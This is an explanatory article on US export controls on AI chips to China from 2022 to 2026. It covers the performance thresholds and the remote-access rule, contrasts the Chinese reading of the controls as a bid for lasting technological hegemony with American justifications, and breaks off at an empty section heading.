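# US semiconductor export controls and the Chinese reading of them as a bid for permanent AI superiority

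## What the United States controls, and why a trade rule can be read as a statement of intent

An export control is a rule that requires government permission before listed goods, software or technology go to certain countries, companies or uses. Since October 2022 the United States has used such rules to restrict China's access to AI chips and to the machines, parts and software for making them. AI chips here are processors powerful enough to train or run advanced AI models in a data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the aim as keeping China from getting technology it could use to modernise its military. Chinese officials read the same rules as an attempt to hold back their country's development and preserve American dominance.

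### The chips and who makes them

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers. To train it, a developer repeatedly runs text, images or other data through it, and software adjusts the numbers slightly each time to reduce the model's errors. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and much of it can happen at the same time, so developers use chips that carry out many thousands of operations at once.

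Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of that period, has a peak rate of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a large training run achieves perhaps 40% of the peak. A single H100 would have needed some 3,000 years. Meta used up to 16,000 of them, which cuts the time to about ten weeks. Later models have needed more processing power, usually called compute. Developers also need chips to run a finished model for its users, so the stock of chips limits how many copies can work at once.

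No country makes these chips alone. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design most of the ones sold outside China, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The factories depend on a handful of toolmakers. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Much of the other equipment comes from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Chip designers everywhere rely on software from two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence.

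China has its own chip designers, chiefly Huawei, and a large manufacturer, SMIC. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that SMIC was nonetheless making 7-nanometre phone processors for Huawei by September 2023. These are more advanced than the 14- and 16-nanometre chips at which American restrictions on Chinese factories begin.

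### How US law reaches goods made abroad

US law claims authority over more than the goods that leave the United States. Controls limited to those goods would miss most of this trade, because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, a lawyers' summary, lists the grounds for this authority. The law covers anything exported from the United States and goods of American origin wherever they are. It also covers foreign goods with more than a minimum share of American content, normally 25%, or 10% where the destination is under sanctions. Under the foreign direct product rule, it covers some foreign goods with no American content at all.

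That last ground reaches furthest. Suppose a company in Beijing designs an AI chip and orders it from a factory in Taiwan. Even if the chip contains nothing American and never passes through the United States, the factory may need a BIS licence to ship it to Beijing, because the factory etched it with American machines and the designers used American software. Foreign companies have a strong reason to comply, because BIS can put them on its Entity List, a list of organisations that nobody may send controlled American goods to without permission. A chip factory cut off from American suppliers would struggle to operate.

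In December 2024 BIS extended the principle to chipmaking tools. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the new version covers any foreign-made tool containing even one chip of American origin, and that BIS told exporters to presume every tool contains one. In theory, it therefore covers almost every chipmaking tool in the world. The actual restrictions are narrower. A selected group of tools needs a licence to go anywhere in China, and most of the rest need one only if they are going to particular Chinese factories. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* notes that BIS also offered exemptions to countries, such as Japan and the Netherlands, that adopt matching controls.

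### The rules in order

A licence requirement still allows exporters to apply for permission to ship controlled goods. BIS publishes a review policy for each kind of export. Under a "presumption of denial" an application will almost certainly fail, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. Some of the most important changes since 2022 have altered the review policy but not the list of controlled goods.

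| Date | Measure | What became controlled, or ceased to be |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First rule | Exports to China of fast AI chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking tools; goods for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories; help from Americans to such factories |
| 17 October 2023 | First update | AI chips under a new, wider performance test; more chipmaking tools; chips for Chinese-owned companies outside China; chip exports to a further group of countries |
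| 2 December 2024 | Second update | High-bandwidth memory; more chipmaking tools and their software; 140 more organisations on the Entity List |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Advanced chips worldwide, with limits by country; the weights of some advanced AI models. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule |
| April and July 2025 | H20 decisions | A licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip (April); a government promise to grant licences (July) |
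| December 2025 and January 2026 | H200 decisions | President Trump's approval of sales of Nvidia's H200 (8 December); case-by-case review in place of presumed denial (15 January) |
| 19 November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Chips for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies; advanced chips for five more countries |

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on its own speed and one on the speed at which it exchanges data with neighbouring chips. Nvidia slowed the links between chips, left the processors largely unchanged, and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises BIS for relying too heavily on link speed, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. The October 2023 update removed the link-speed limit.

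Unlike the older controls on China, the Diffusion Rule would have governed where AI chips went in every country, including friendly ones. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a system of tiers, with 18 favoured countries at the top and caps on the computing power that many others could import. The rule also created the first control on model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS dropped enforcement just before the deadline and left the older controls on China in place.

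### Measuring a chip

The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP: operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number it works with. For an H100 the sum is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

Multiplying by bit length prevents a manufacturer from changing a chip's score by choosing which number format to quote. The same chip performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 is again about 15,800. The formula in the regulations, 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, gives the same result because it counts a multiplication and the addition that follows as one step, then doubles the count.

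The October 2023 update puts any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more in the strictest category (Mondaq, *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment*, 2023). The H100's TPP is more than three times that. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the update. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, about half the threshold and 15% of the H100's.

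The H20 also had to pass a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. BIS had added this test to stop manufacturers from replacing one strong chip with several weaker ones. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 escapes the controls only if its density is under 3.2, and one between 2,400 and 4,800 only if its density is under 1.6. The H20's processor covers 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9 and it passed. With 32 more points of TPP, its limit would have been 1.6 and it would have failed.

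TPP leaves out memory, which matters a great deal when a finished model is answering users, because the processor then spends much of its time waiting for data. The H20's memory delivers about 4,000 gigabytes a second, more than the H100's 3,350. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which eased the policy on H200-class chips, limits memory as well as TPP. It allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also about 15,800. The rule's other example, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of roughly 20,900, just under the limit.

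The November 2026 rule applies the same unit to data centres, setting a limit of 12,000,000 on the combined TPP of all the covered chips to which Chinese companies have access. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch figure repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With that many chips, at the same 40% efficiency as before, Meta's 2024 training run would have taken four years. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the earlier Diffusion Rule would have treated more than twice as much computing power as a small order, which companies could export without a licence.

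### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Remote access means renting the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving the chips. By the middle of the decade it had become an apparently lawful way around the controls. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that they seemed free to rent time on them in nearby countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of AI chips. Some of those chips probably also went on to China illegally, though a company that could rent them had less reason to smuggle them.

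Congress tried to close the gap before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, which stalled in the Senate, and later passed a revised version, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). The bill has not become law. Without it, the legal basis for the November rule is uncertain, because BIS had lobbied for the bill and had earlier told companies that supplying computing capacity was a service outside its regulations. WilmerHale's lawyers doubt that existing law gives the agency all the powers it has now used. They also see signs of a quarrel inside the government. In an unusual step, the agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. The "super intelligence" chips of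 the title are the same class of hardware that earlier rules called advanced computing items.

The core of the rule is a worldwide control on data centres. A supplier of covered chips needs a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. "Chinese" here includes any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, and the rule treats Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo in the same way. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) sets out the details. Data centres that work as a single pool count as one, so dividing the chips between linked sites does not avoid the threshold. Indirect use also counts, such as when a customer from a third country rents the chips to train a model for a company in China. The control still applies after the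 sale, so an operator that bought chips for local customers needs permission to switch to Chinese customers. If a data centre will not identify its customers, the supplier must either assume that a licence is required or resolve the doubt before shipping.

BIS will review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

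The rule exempts computing power that goes only to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and video platforms use to rank what each user sees. Systems that generate text, images, software or any other new content do not qualify, and neither do recommenders that contain such a model. Anyone relying on the exemption must report the arrangement to BIS.

Separately from the data-centre control, most exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence, whatever their use. BIS considers these five countries more likely than most to be routes for diverting chips to China. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt as long as the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among preapproved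 entities.

The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips (National Law Review, 2026), so the repeal does not reduce its authority over chips made abroad.

BIS also claims in the rule that some of this renting was illegal all along, which has alarmed the industry. Since October 2023 its regulations have required a licence for chips supplied "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, and it now interprets this to cover data centres where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. It has invited violators to turn themselves in. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deals contestable.

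### Reading intent from a rule

A government trying to work out what a rival wants has to reason from what the rival does. US thresholds and licence policies are public and exact, but the intent behind them is ambiguous. After the Cold War, the United States used export controls mostly to stop the spread of weapons and the goods needed to make them, and it usually acted together with other governments. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls* explains that the October 2022 rule broke with that pattern because the United States acted alone, singled out one country, and restricted commercial goods several steps removed from any weapon.

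An H100 that trains a model to guide missiles can also train one to read X-rays. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* adds that China deliberately ties its commercial technology companies to its armed forces, so a control cannot restrict the military alone. A government that wanted only to deny China certain weapons would therefore have grounds to write a broad rule, but so would one set on containment, the policy of holding down a rival's overall power. Because either aim could produce the same rule, Beijing has to guess at the purpose.

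Scholars of international relations call it a security dilemma when steps that one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe and provoke a response. Suppose a country builds missile defences to protect its cities. Its neighbour, which relies on the threat of retaliation to deter an attack, worries that its missiles would no longer get through, so it builds more. The first country sees the new missiles and concludes that it was right to want defences. This can happen even if neither country intends any aggression.

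A lead in AI matters more if it could become permanent. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked whether the first developer of a machine far more capable than people would gain one. A state that takes this possibility seriously has reason to fear a rival's lead in AI even if it believes the rival's current leaders mean no harm, because later leaders would inherit the lead and might use it differently.

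Reassurance is the attempt to persuade a rival that one does not intend to dominate or attack it. Words alone do this badly, since a state that did intend to dominate would say the same things. A costly signal can work, because it is an act that a state with other intentions would avoid, as it would have to give up too much. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its army by half a million troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade the West would have needed those tanks, so giving them up gave Western governments evidence of peaceful intent that years of declarations had not.

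Reassurance differs from an assurance, which is a promise to stop pressure if the target complies. Washington would be giving China an assurance if it promised to lift a particular control once China ended a particular practice. To reassure China, Washington would have to show that it is not seeking dominance, whether or not China changes its behavior.

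## China's official reading: containment and technological hegemony

BIS issued the first chip rule on 7 October 2022. Asked about it the next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said Washington was abusing export controls "to maintain its sci-tech hegemony", according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 8, 2022*. Mao added that the controls would not hold back China's development and would also hurt American companies.

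From the start, Chinese officials accused the United States of "hegemony", a broader charge than unfair treatment of some companies. The word is harsher in Chinese diplomacy than in English. The Chinese term, *baquan*, means domination by force, and Beijing used it during the Cold War to condemn both superpowers. In February 2023 the foreign ministry published a long paper, *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, with a chapter on technology under the heading of monopoly and suppression. The paper presented the chip controls as part of the same pattern as American pressure on Japan's chip industry in the 1980s.

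Chinese officials did not always accuse Washington of seeking permanent superiority when they had the chance. Five days after the first rule, the White House published a National Security Strategy that gave priority to "an enduring competitive edge" over China. The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 13, 2022* records that a reporter read the phrase to Mao. Mao did not cite the word "enduring", but criticised a "Cold War zero-sum mentality" and asked the United States to honour President Biden's "five noes", promises that included not seeking a new Cold War and not trying to change China's political system.

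### From hegemony to containment

The word "containment" became prominent in March 2023, when Xi Jinping told delegates to a political advisory body that Western countries led by the United States had carried out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China". Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2023), reported the remark, citing the state news agency Xinhua. *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech* (Wong, Zhai and Areddy, 2023) treated it as a departure because Xi had generally avoided criticising the United States directly in public. But Xi's remark was about Western policy as a whole and did not mention chips or AI.

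In November 2023, a month after BIS had tightened the rules, Xi met Biden near San Francisco and complained to him in person about export controls, investment screening and sanctions. He called the stifling of China's technological progress "nothing but a move to contain" its development and deprive its people of their right to develop. He also said that China had no plan to surpass or unseat the United States. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published this account in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), which also records Biden's reply that the United States does not seek to contain or suppress China's development.

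In a phone call in April 2024, Xi added a warning that if Washington was set on holding down China's high technology, China was "not going to sit back and watch". The next day a reporter asked Wang Wenbin, another spokesperson, what Xi had meant. Wang read out a summary of the call and did not explain the phrase (ministry transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on April 3, 2024*).

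Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office (2024) printed the English and Chinese accounts of that call side by side, and they differ on who used the key word, "contain". In the English version, Xi objects to "containing" China's high-tech development, and Biden's reply that he does not want to "curtail" it sounds evasive. In the Chinese version, Xi's verb is *daya* (suppress), and Biden uses *ezhi*, the usual word for containment, to deny the charge outright.

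Xi put the case most fully when he met Biden in Lima in November 2024. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2024) lists four red lines: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political path and system, and its right to development. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thought this was probably the first time a Chinese president had raised them with a US president. Xi also said that neither country should deprive the other of its right to development "so as to maintain its leading status". He phrased this as a rule for both countries, though only the United States had a lead to maintain. He dismissed "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's slogan for strict controls on a narrow range of technologies, as unworthy of a major country.

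### A milder tone in November 2026

BIS announced the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, and Beijing responded the next day. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security, abusing export controls and interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* in the state-run Global Times. Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it unreasonably suppressed China's high-tech industries, according to a second Global Times report. Both ministries complained that Washington had gone against what the two presidents had agreed.

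Neither ministry spoke of hegemony, containment or a right to development in the statements the newspaper quoted. Guo had another chance to use such terms on 23 November, when a reporter asked about President Trump's statement that he wanted to sell China only less advanced chips. That is close to saying that he wanted to keep China behind, but Guo answered that China had already made its position clear, Global Times reported.

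Upcoming diplomacy probably explains some of this restraint. Xi was about to host Trump in Shenzhen for their third summit of the year, officials were preparing a first dialogue on AI safety, and a tariff truce was due to expire in January, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. People outside government still voiced the harsher reading in print. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times that nationality would matter less if security were the only concern, so the exemption for companies with American parents showed that commercial advantage and American dominance were also part of the aim.

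The ministries also continued to use the language of hegemony. In July 2026 American officials threatened sanctions over distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. MOFCOM called the threat "a typical form of AI hegemonism" in *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*. This is the most direct official charge about dominance in AI, though it concerned distillation rather than chips.

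### Five different charges

Chinese statements usually run several accusations together. They differ a good deal in what they imply about American aims.

| Charge | What Chinese officials say | What it alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Stretching "national security" | Security is a pretext for restricting ordinary commerce | Protectionism and discrimination |
| Preserving hegemony | The controls keep the United States on top in science and technology | A bid for lasting superiority |
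| Denying the right to development | The controls hold back China's economy and its people's prospects | Containment, whatever happens to the American lead |
| Reaching into third countries | Washington dictates what foreign companies may sell and to whom | Coercion and disregard for sovereignty |
| Breaking leaders' understandings | New measures contradict what the presidents agreed | Bad faith |

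The complaint about national security is by far the most common, and it has become a formula. MOFCOM used nearly the same words about the October 2023 update (Wang, 2023, *MOC slams new chip restrictions by US*), additions to the Entity List in September 2025 (*MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Adding Multiple Chinese Entities*), and a bill in Congress in April 2026 (*MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. House Foreign Affairs Committee’s Passage*). Officials repeat the formula whatever the measure, so it is weak evidence of what they think any one measure is for, and their departures from it are more informative.

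Of China's charges, hegemony comes closest to the fear of permanent superiority. But officials speak of Washington maintaining a lead in technology generally, and none of the statements here accuses it of seeking a decisive strategic advantage in AI. Chinese leaders may well worry about that in private, but their public argument would make sense even if AI turned out to be an ordinary industry.

The UN General Assembly declared a "right to development" in 1986, and the United States cast the only vote against. The declaration asks states to cooperate in removing obstacles to development, but only a generous reading would give one country a claim to another's best chips. The Communist Party also has a domestic interest in development because it has based much of its authority on rising living standards. By making development a red line alongside Taiwan, Xi put technology restrictions among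 the disputes on which Chinese leaders say they cannot bargain.

In May 2025 MOFCOM extended the development argument to other countries, saying that a BIS warning deprived them of their right to develop advanced chips and AI, according to Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*. BIS had warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate American rules. The episode supports Beijing's case better than most. Washington was discouraging the use of a Chinese product rather than withholding an American one, so the warning is hard to describe as keeping American technology out of Chinese weapons.

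The charge of broken understandings is the hardest to check. In November 2026 neither ministry named the understanding that the rule had violated.

### American words as evidence

Chinese writers have relied heavily on Americans' statements as evidence that Washington wants dominance. Two weeks after the first rule, China Daily's *Banning tech exports to China counterproductive* (2022), an editorial in the English-language state newspaper, quoted a September 2022 speech in which Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. The editorial contrasted the speech with BIS's military justification for the rule and concluded that Washington was turning technology into a weapon before anyone had put it to any use.

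Sullivan's remark is better evidence than most of what the ministries offer. He was a senior official, he spoke three weeks before the rule, and he was talking about a lead, which is a broader aim than a military safeguard. But the editorial overreached when it quoted him as calling export controls a means "to impose costs on adversaries", because at that point in the speech he was drawing a lesson from the sanctions on Russia.

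In its complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO), China's government quoted the 2018 statute behind the controls, which calls for maintaining American "leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing sectors". It argued from this language and the breadth of the rules that Washington restricts civilian goods to weaken other countries' technology and "preserve its technology edge", as Jaffe (2026) recounts in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*. But Congress was partly giving a reason for restraint, since it added in the same passage that leadership depends on American companies being competitive in world markets and told officials to avoid controls that would damage that leadership.

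In the complaint, China also counted some 2,800 items on the American control list, against about 1,800 under international agreements. The difference supports the claim that Washington goes well beyond what other governments have agreed to restrict, though it does not prove a motive.

### The case at the WTO

China filed its WTO complaint on 12 December 2022. A WTO dispute opens with consultations, and if those fail, the complaining country can request a panel ruling. China has amended its request three times, most recently in January 2025, and has not taken the case to a panel. In *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, the US Trade Representative still lists the case as pending.

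China's main claims rest on two articles of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty at the core of WTO law. Article I forbids a member to treat one trading partner worse than another, and BIS presumes it will refuse many licences for China but approve licences for some other countries. Article XI forbids most bans and quotas on exports, and a licence that BIS expects to refuse is hard to tell from a ban.

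Jaffe thinks the first stage of the case is a close call, even though China should win it easily on that argument, because in nearly eighty years no GATT or WTO body has found that an export control broke either article. Governments have rarely brought such complaints. Czechoslovakia complained about American controls in 1949, and the other members voted it down. South Korea complained in 2019 about Japanese controls on chipmaking materials, then withdrew the case when relations improved. Jaffe finds the reasoning in the few precedents too thin to settle much.

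If a panel did find a violation, the United States would invoke Article XXI, which lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain circumstances, including a time of war or "other emergency in international relations". The United States holds that each country decides this for itself. Replying to Taiwan's request to join the talks in the case, María Pagán, the US ambassador to the WTO, wrote that security issues are "not susceptible to review" in WTO disputes (Pagán, 2023).

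WTO panels disagree. Days before China filed, one rejected the security defence of Trump's 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium because it found no such emergency, as Kanth (2022) reported in *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*. Kim (2025), writing about American chip subsidies, reads the panels as reserving the exception for war or a complete break in diplomatic, trade and political relations. On that reading, the exception would not cover the United States and China, whose presidents meet three times in a year.

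Washington would have a better argument under another part of the same article, which covers trade in goods carried on "directly or indirectly" to supply a military establishment and, unlike the emergency clause, does not require a crisis. A panel would then have to decide how much of what Chinese companies buy ends up serving the armed forces, which is also the factual question underlying the dispute over intent.

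Even a clear victory would change little. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since 2019, so a losing government can leave a ruling unresolved by appealing it. The complaint is more useful to China as a way to win support from other governments. In Geneva, Kanth reported, its delegates told other members that the foreign direct product rule was "trespassing the sovereign rights" of countries that had never agreed to restrict trade with China, an objection that any country with a chip industry could understand.

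### What China asks of the United Nations

Beijing began building a multilateral case before the chip controls existed. In December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology, over the opposition of the United States and most of its allies. It urged governments not to keep restrictions on peaceful trade that conflict with their treaty obligations, and asked the Secretary-General to collect members' views on the problem. Non-binding follow-up resolutions have kept the subject on the agenda.

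Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after BIS tightened the chip rules. The initiative says that all countries, whatever their size or political system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress, and it opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies" and unilateral coercion. It also supports discussion of a UN institution to govern AI. The text does not name the United States, but the United States is clearly the target. The ministry was still using this language in November 2026, when Mao Ning rejected "exclusive groupings" in response to reports of an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, Global Times reported.

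The third document is a white paper on arms control. According to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 27, 2025*, the government had issued only two before it, in 1995 and 2005. In the paper, China supports nonproliferation but asks governments not to use it as an excuse to withhold technology meant for peaceful uses. In effect, China is asking for a return to the multilateral, weapons-focused controls of the years after the Cold War.

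All three proposals depend on distinguishing peaceful technology from military technology. Inspectors can often do this for a centrifuge or a missile engine, but they mostly cannot for an AI chip, because the same processor is used for both. A principle of free trade in peaceful technology does not solve this problem, and an American official could accept the principle in full and still refuse to license any H100s.

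### Western analysts who agree

Some Western writers reached a similar reading within days of the first rule. Jon Bateman, of the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, wrote in *Foreign Policy* in October 2022 that the controls showed a determination to thwart Chinese capabilities at a broad and basic level. He accepted the military concerns but thought the economic damage to China would be far out of proportion to them. Edward Luce of the *Financial Times* went further a week later and called containment Biden's explicit goal. Neither can be suspected of repeating Beijing's line, but both were interpreting the same rule and official speeches as *China Daily*, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

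In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in 2025, Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at a consultancy that advises international businesses, traces the policy to two ideas. Researchers worried about dangerous AI had proposed controlling it through the supply of compute, and officials around Sullivan had become interested in "choke points", technologies that a rival needs and cannot make. Triolo says the two ideas merged around 2021 and 2022, turning a general concern about misuse into an effort to slow China's AI companies. He thinks the belief that whoever first builds human-level AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage now drives the policy.

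If Triolo is right, the policy does aim at a lead, but in large part because Washington fears that China will get there first. The Foreign Ministry, by contrast, portrays the United States as a hegemon guarding its privileges. Triolo also doubts that officials in Beijing have thought through the implications of the argument about decisive advantage, though they are aware of it.

Triolo's case against the military justification is weaker. He writes that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the military, but CSIS holds that China deliberately ties its commercial technology firms to its military. Even if Triolo is right about these companies today, American planners worry about what China could make them do later.

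### China's own restrictions

An obvious objection is that China restricts technology too. It has limited exports of minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, and keeps its own blacklists. On 22 June 2026 MOFCOM barred exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to ten American companies and organisations.

MOFCOM defended that decision at a press conference three days later (China's Ministry of Commerce (2026)). It said that China was protecting national security and meeting its non-proliferation obligations, and that Washington had left it "no choice" by just having added Chinese companies to a list of alleged military suppliers. It also pointed out that the American companies it had targeted were all military-related. This is a reasonable defence, since China is responding to US restrictions on a whole country's computing with measures against companies that supply armed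 forces.

The two reasons fit together awkwardly, though, because a dangerous export is dangerous whatever Washington does. Beijing has also treated some of its controls as negotiable. In November 2025, after Xi and Trump agreed to a truce, MOFCOM suspended one clause of its 2024 restrictions on dual-use exports to the United States for a little over a year, in *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025) ("Decision to adjust the implementation of Announcement No. 46 of 2024").

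Beijing's defence is weakest on third countries. In October 2025 MOFCOM announced that some goods made entirely outside China would need its permission to be exported if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The American threshold for most foreign goods is 25%. China was claiming the kind of authority over other countries' trade that it calls long-arm jurisdiction when Washington exercises it. MOFCOM suspended the rule a month later under the same truce.

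## Two American justifications: a limited military safeguard and a lasting lead

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained American technology policy in two ways within eight months. In September 2022 he said the United States needed the largest lead it could get in certain technologies, including advanced chips, a statement Chinese commentators quote. In April 2023 he described the chip controls as narrow measures to stop rivals from using American technology against the United States, a description Chinese officials dismiss. Serious arguments support both explanations.

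### The controls as a military safeguard

When BIS issued the first rule in October 2022, it warned that China could use advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction. It also warned that China could use AI to speed up military planning, run autonomous weapons, improve its radar and jamming, and watch its own population in ways that violate human rights, for instance through facial recognition.

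These worries had precedents. In 2015 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China's National University of Defense Technology, which had built what was then the world's fastest supercomputer, because it believed the university's machines were helping to develop nuclear explosives. In 2020 *The New York Times* reported that a computing centre in Urumqi was using Intel and Nvidia chips to analyse surveillance footage in Xinjiang.

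A blacklist can deal with buyers like these once Washington has identified them. The argument for restricting a whole country is that the other buyers are hard to tell apart. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House and now works for the AI company Anthropic, made this argument in a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said Chinese technology companies stopped resisting the security services once Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, had disappeared from public view. Companies that already provide those services with cloud computing and cybersecurity will presumably provide AI as well. On this account, the harm to ordinary Chinese businesses is a side effect that Washington accepts.

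Janet Yellen, Biden's treasury secretary, gave the fullest official statement of what the controls are not for at Johns Hopkins University on 20 April 2023. She said Washington had not designed its security measures to gain a competitive economic advantage or to "stifle China's economic and technological modernization", and would keep to them even where they cost American companies money. She also promised that the measures would be narrow, have clear objectives and change with circumstances, and that Washington would explain its reasons to other governments. These commitments were useful because a rival can compare a rule with its stated objective even if it cannot see the motive behind it.

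A week later, at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Sullivan summed up the policy as "a small yard and high fence", the slogan that Xi later dismissed. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023) said the controls would stay focused on technology that "could tilt the military balance" and affected only a few countries intent on challenging the United States militarily. He denied Beijing's charge of a "technology blockade" and said that key allies had adopted restrictions because of their own security concerns and that American trade with China had set a record the year before.

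The trade record is reasonable evidence that Washington was not trying to strangle China's economy as a whole. It is much weaker evidence about chips, because they can matter far more to a country's future than their share of trade suggests. The assurance is also harder to accept in light of the rest of the speech, in which Sullivan presented the controls as one part of an economic strategy that began with rebuilding American industry. He complained that Chinese subsidies had helped erode American competitiveness in critical technologies, and wanted the United States and its partners to have a "leading-edge techno-industrial base". A suspicious listener could conclude that the military safeguard also served an economic programme. But most of that programme was investment at home and cooperation with other countries, which can put the United States ahead without restricting China's progress.

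### How Beijing answered

Yellen repeated her assurance in Beijing in July 2023. China's finance ministry responded by asking for practical steps, including looser export controls. Later that month Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, told the Aspen Security Forum that the chip restrictions were like making a rival swimmer race in an outdated suit while you wear a Speedo. His analogy implied that the United States was handicapping a competitor in order to win, the motive Yellen had disclaimed.

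BIS tightened the chip rules that October, six months after the two speeches. The following March, Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked what credibility a major power could have if it said one thing and did another. Yellen and Sullivan had promised only that the rules would be narrow, which left room for such changes. But the promise was hard to rely on, because Washington alone decided how far the rules could expand and still count as narrow.

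### From two generations ahead to the largest possible lead

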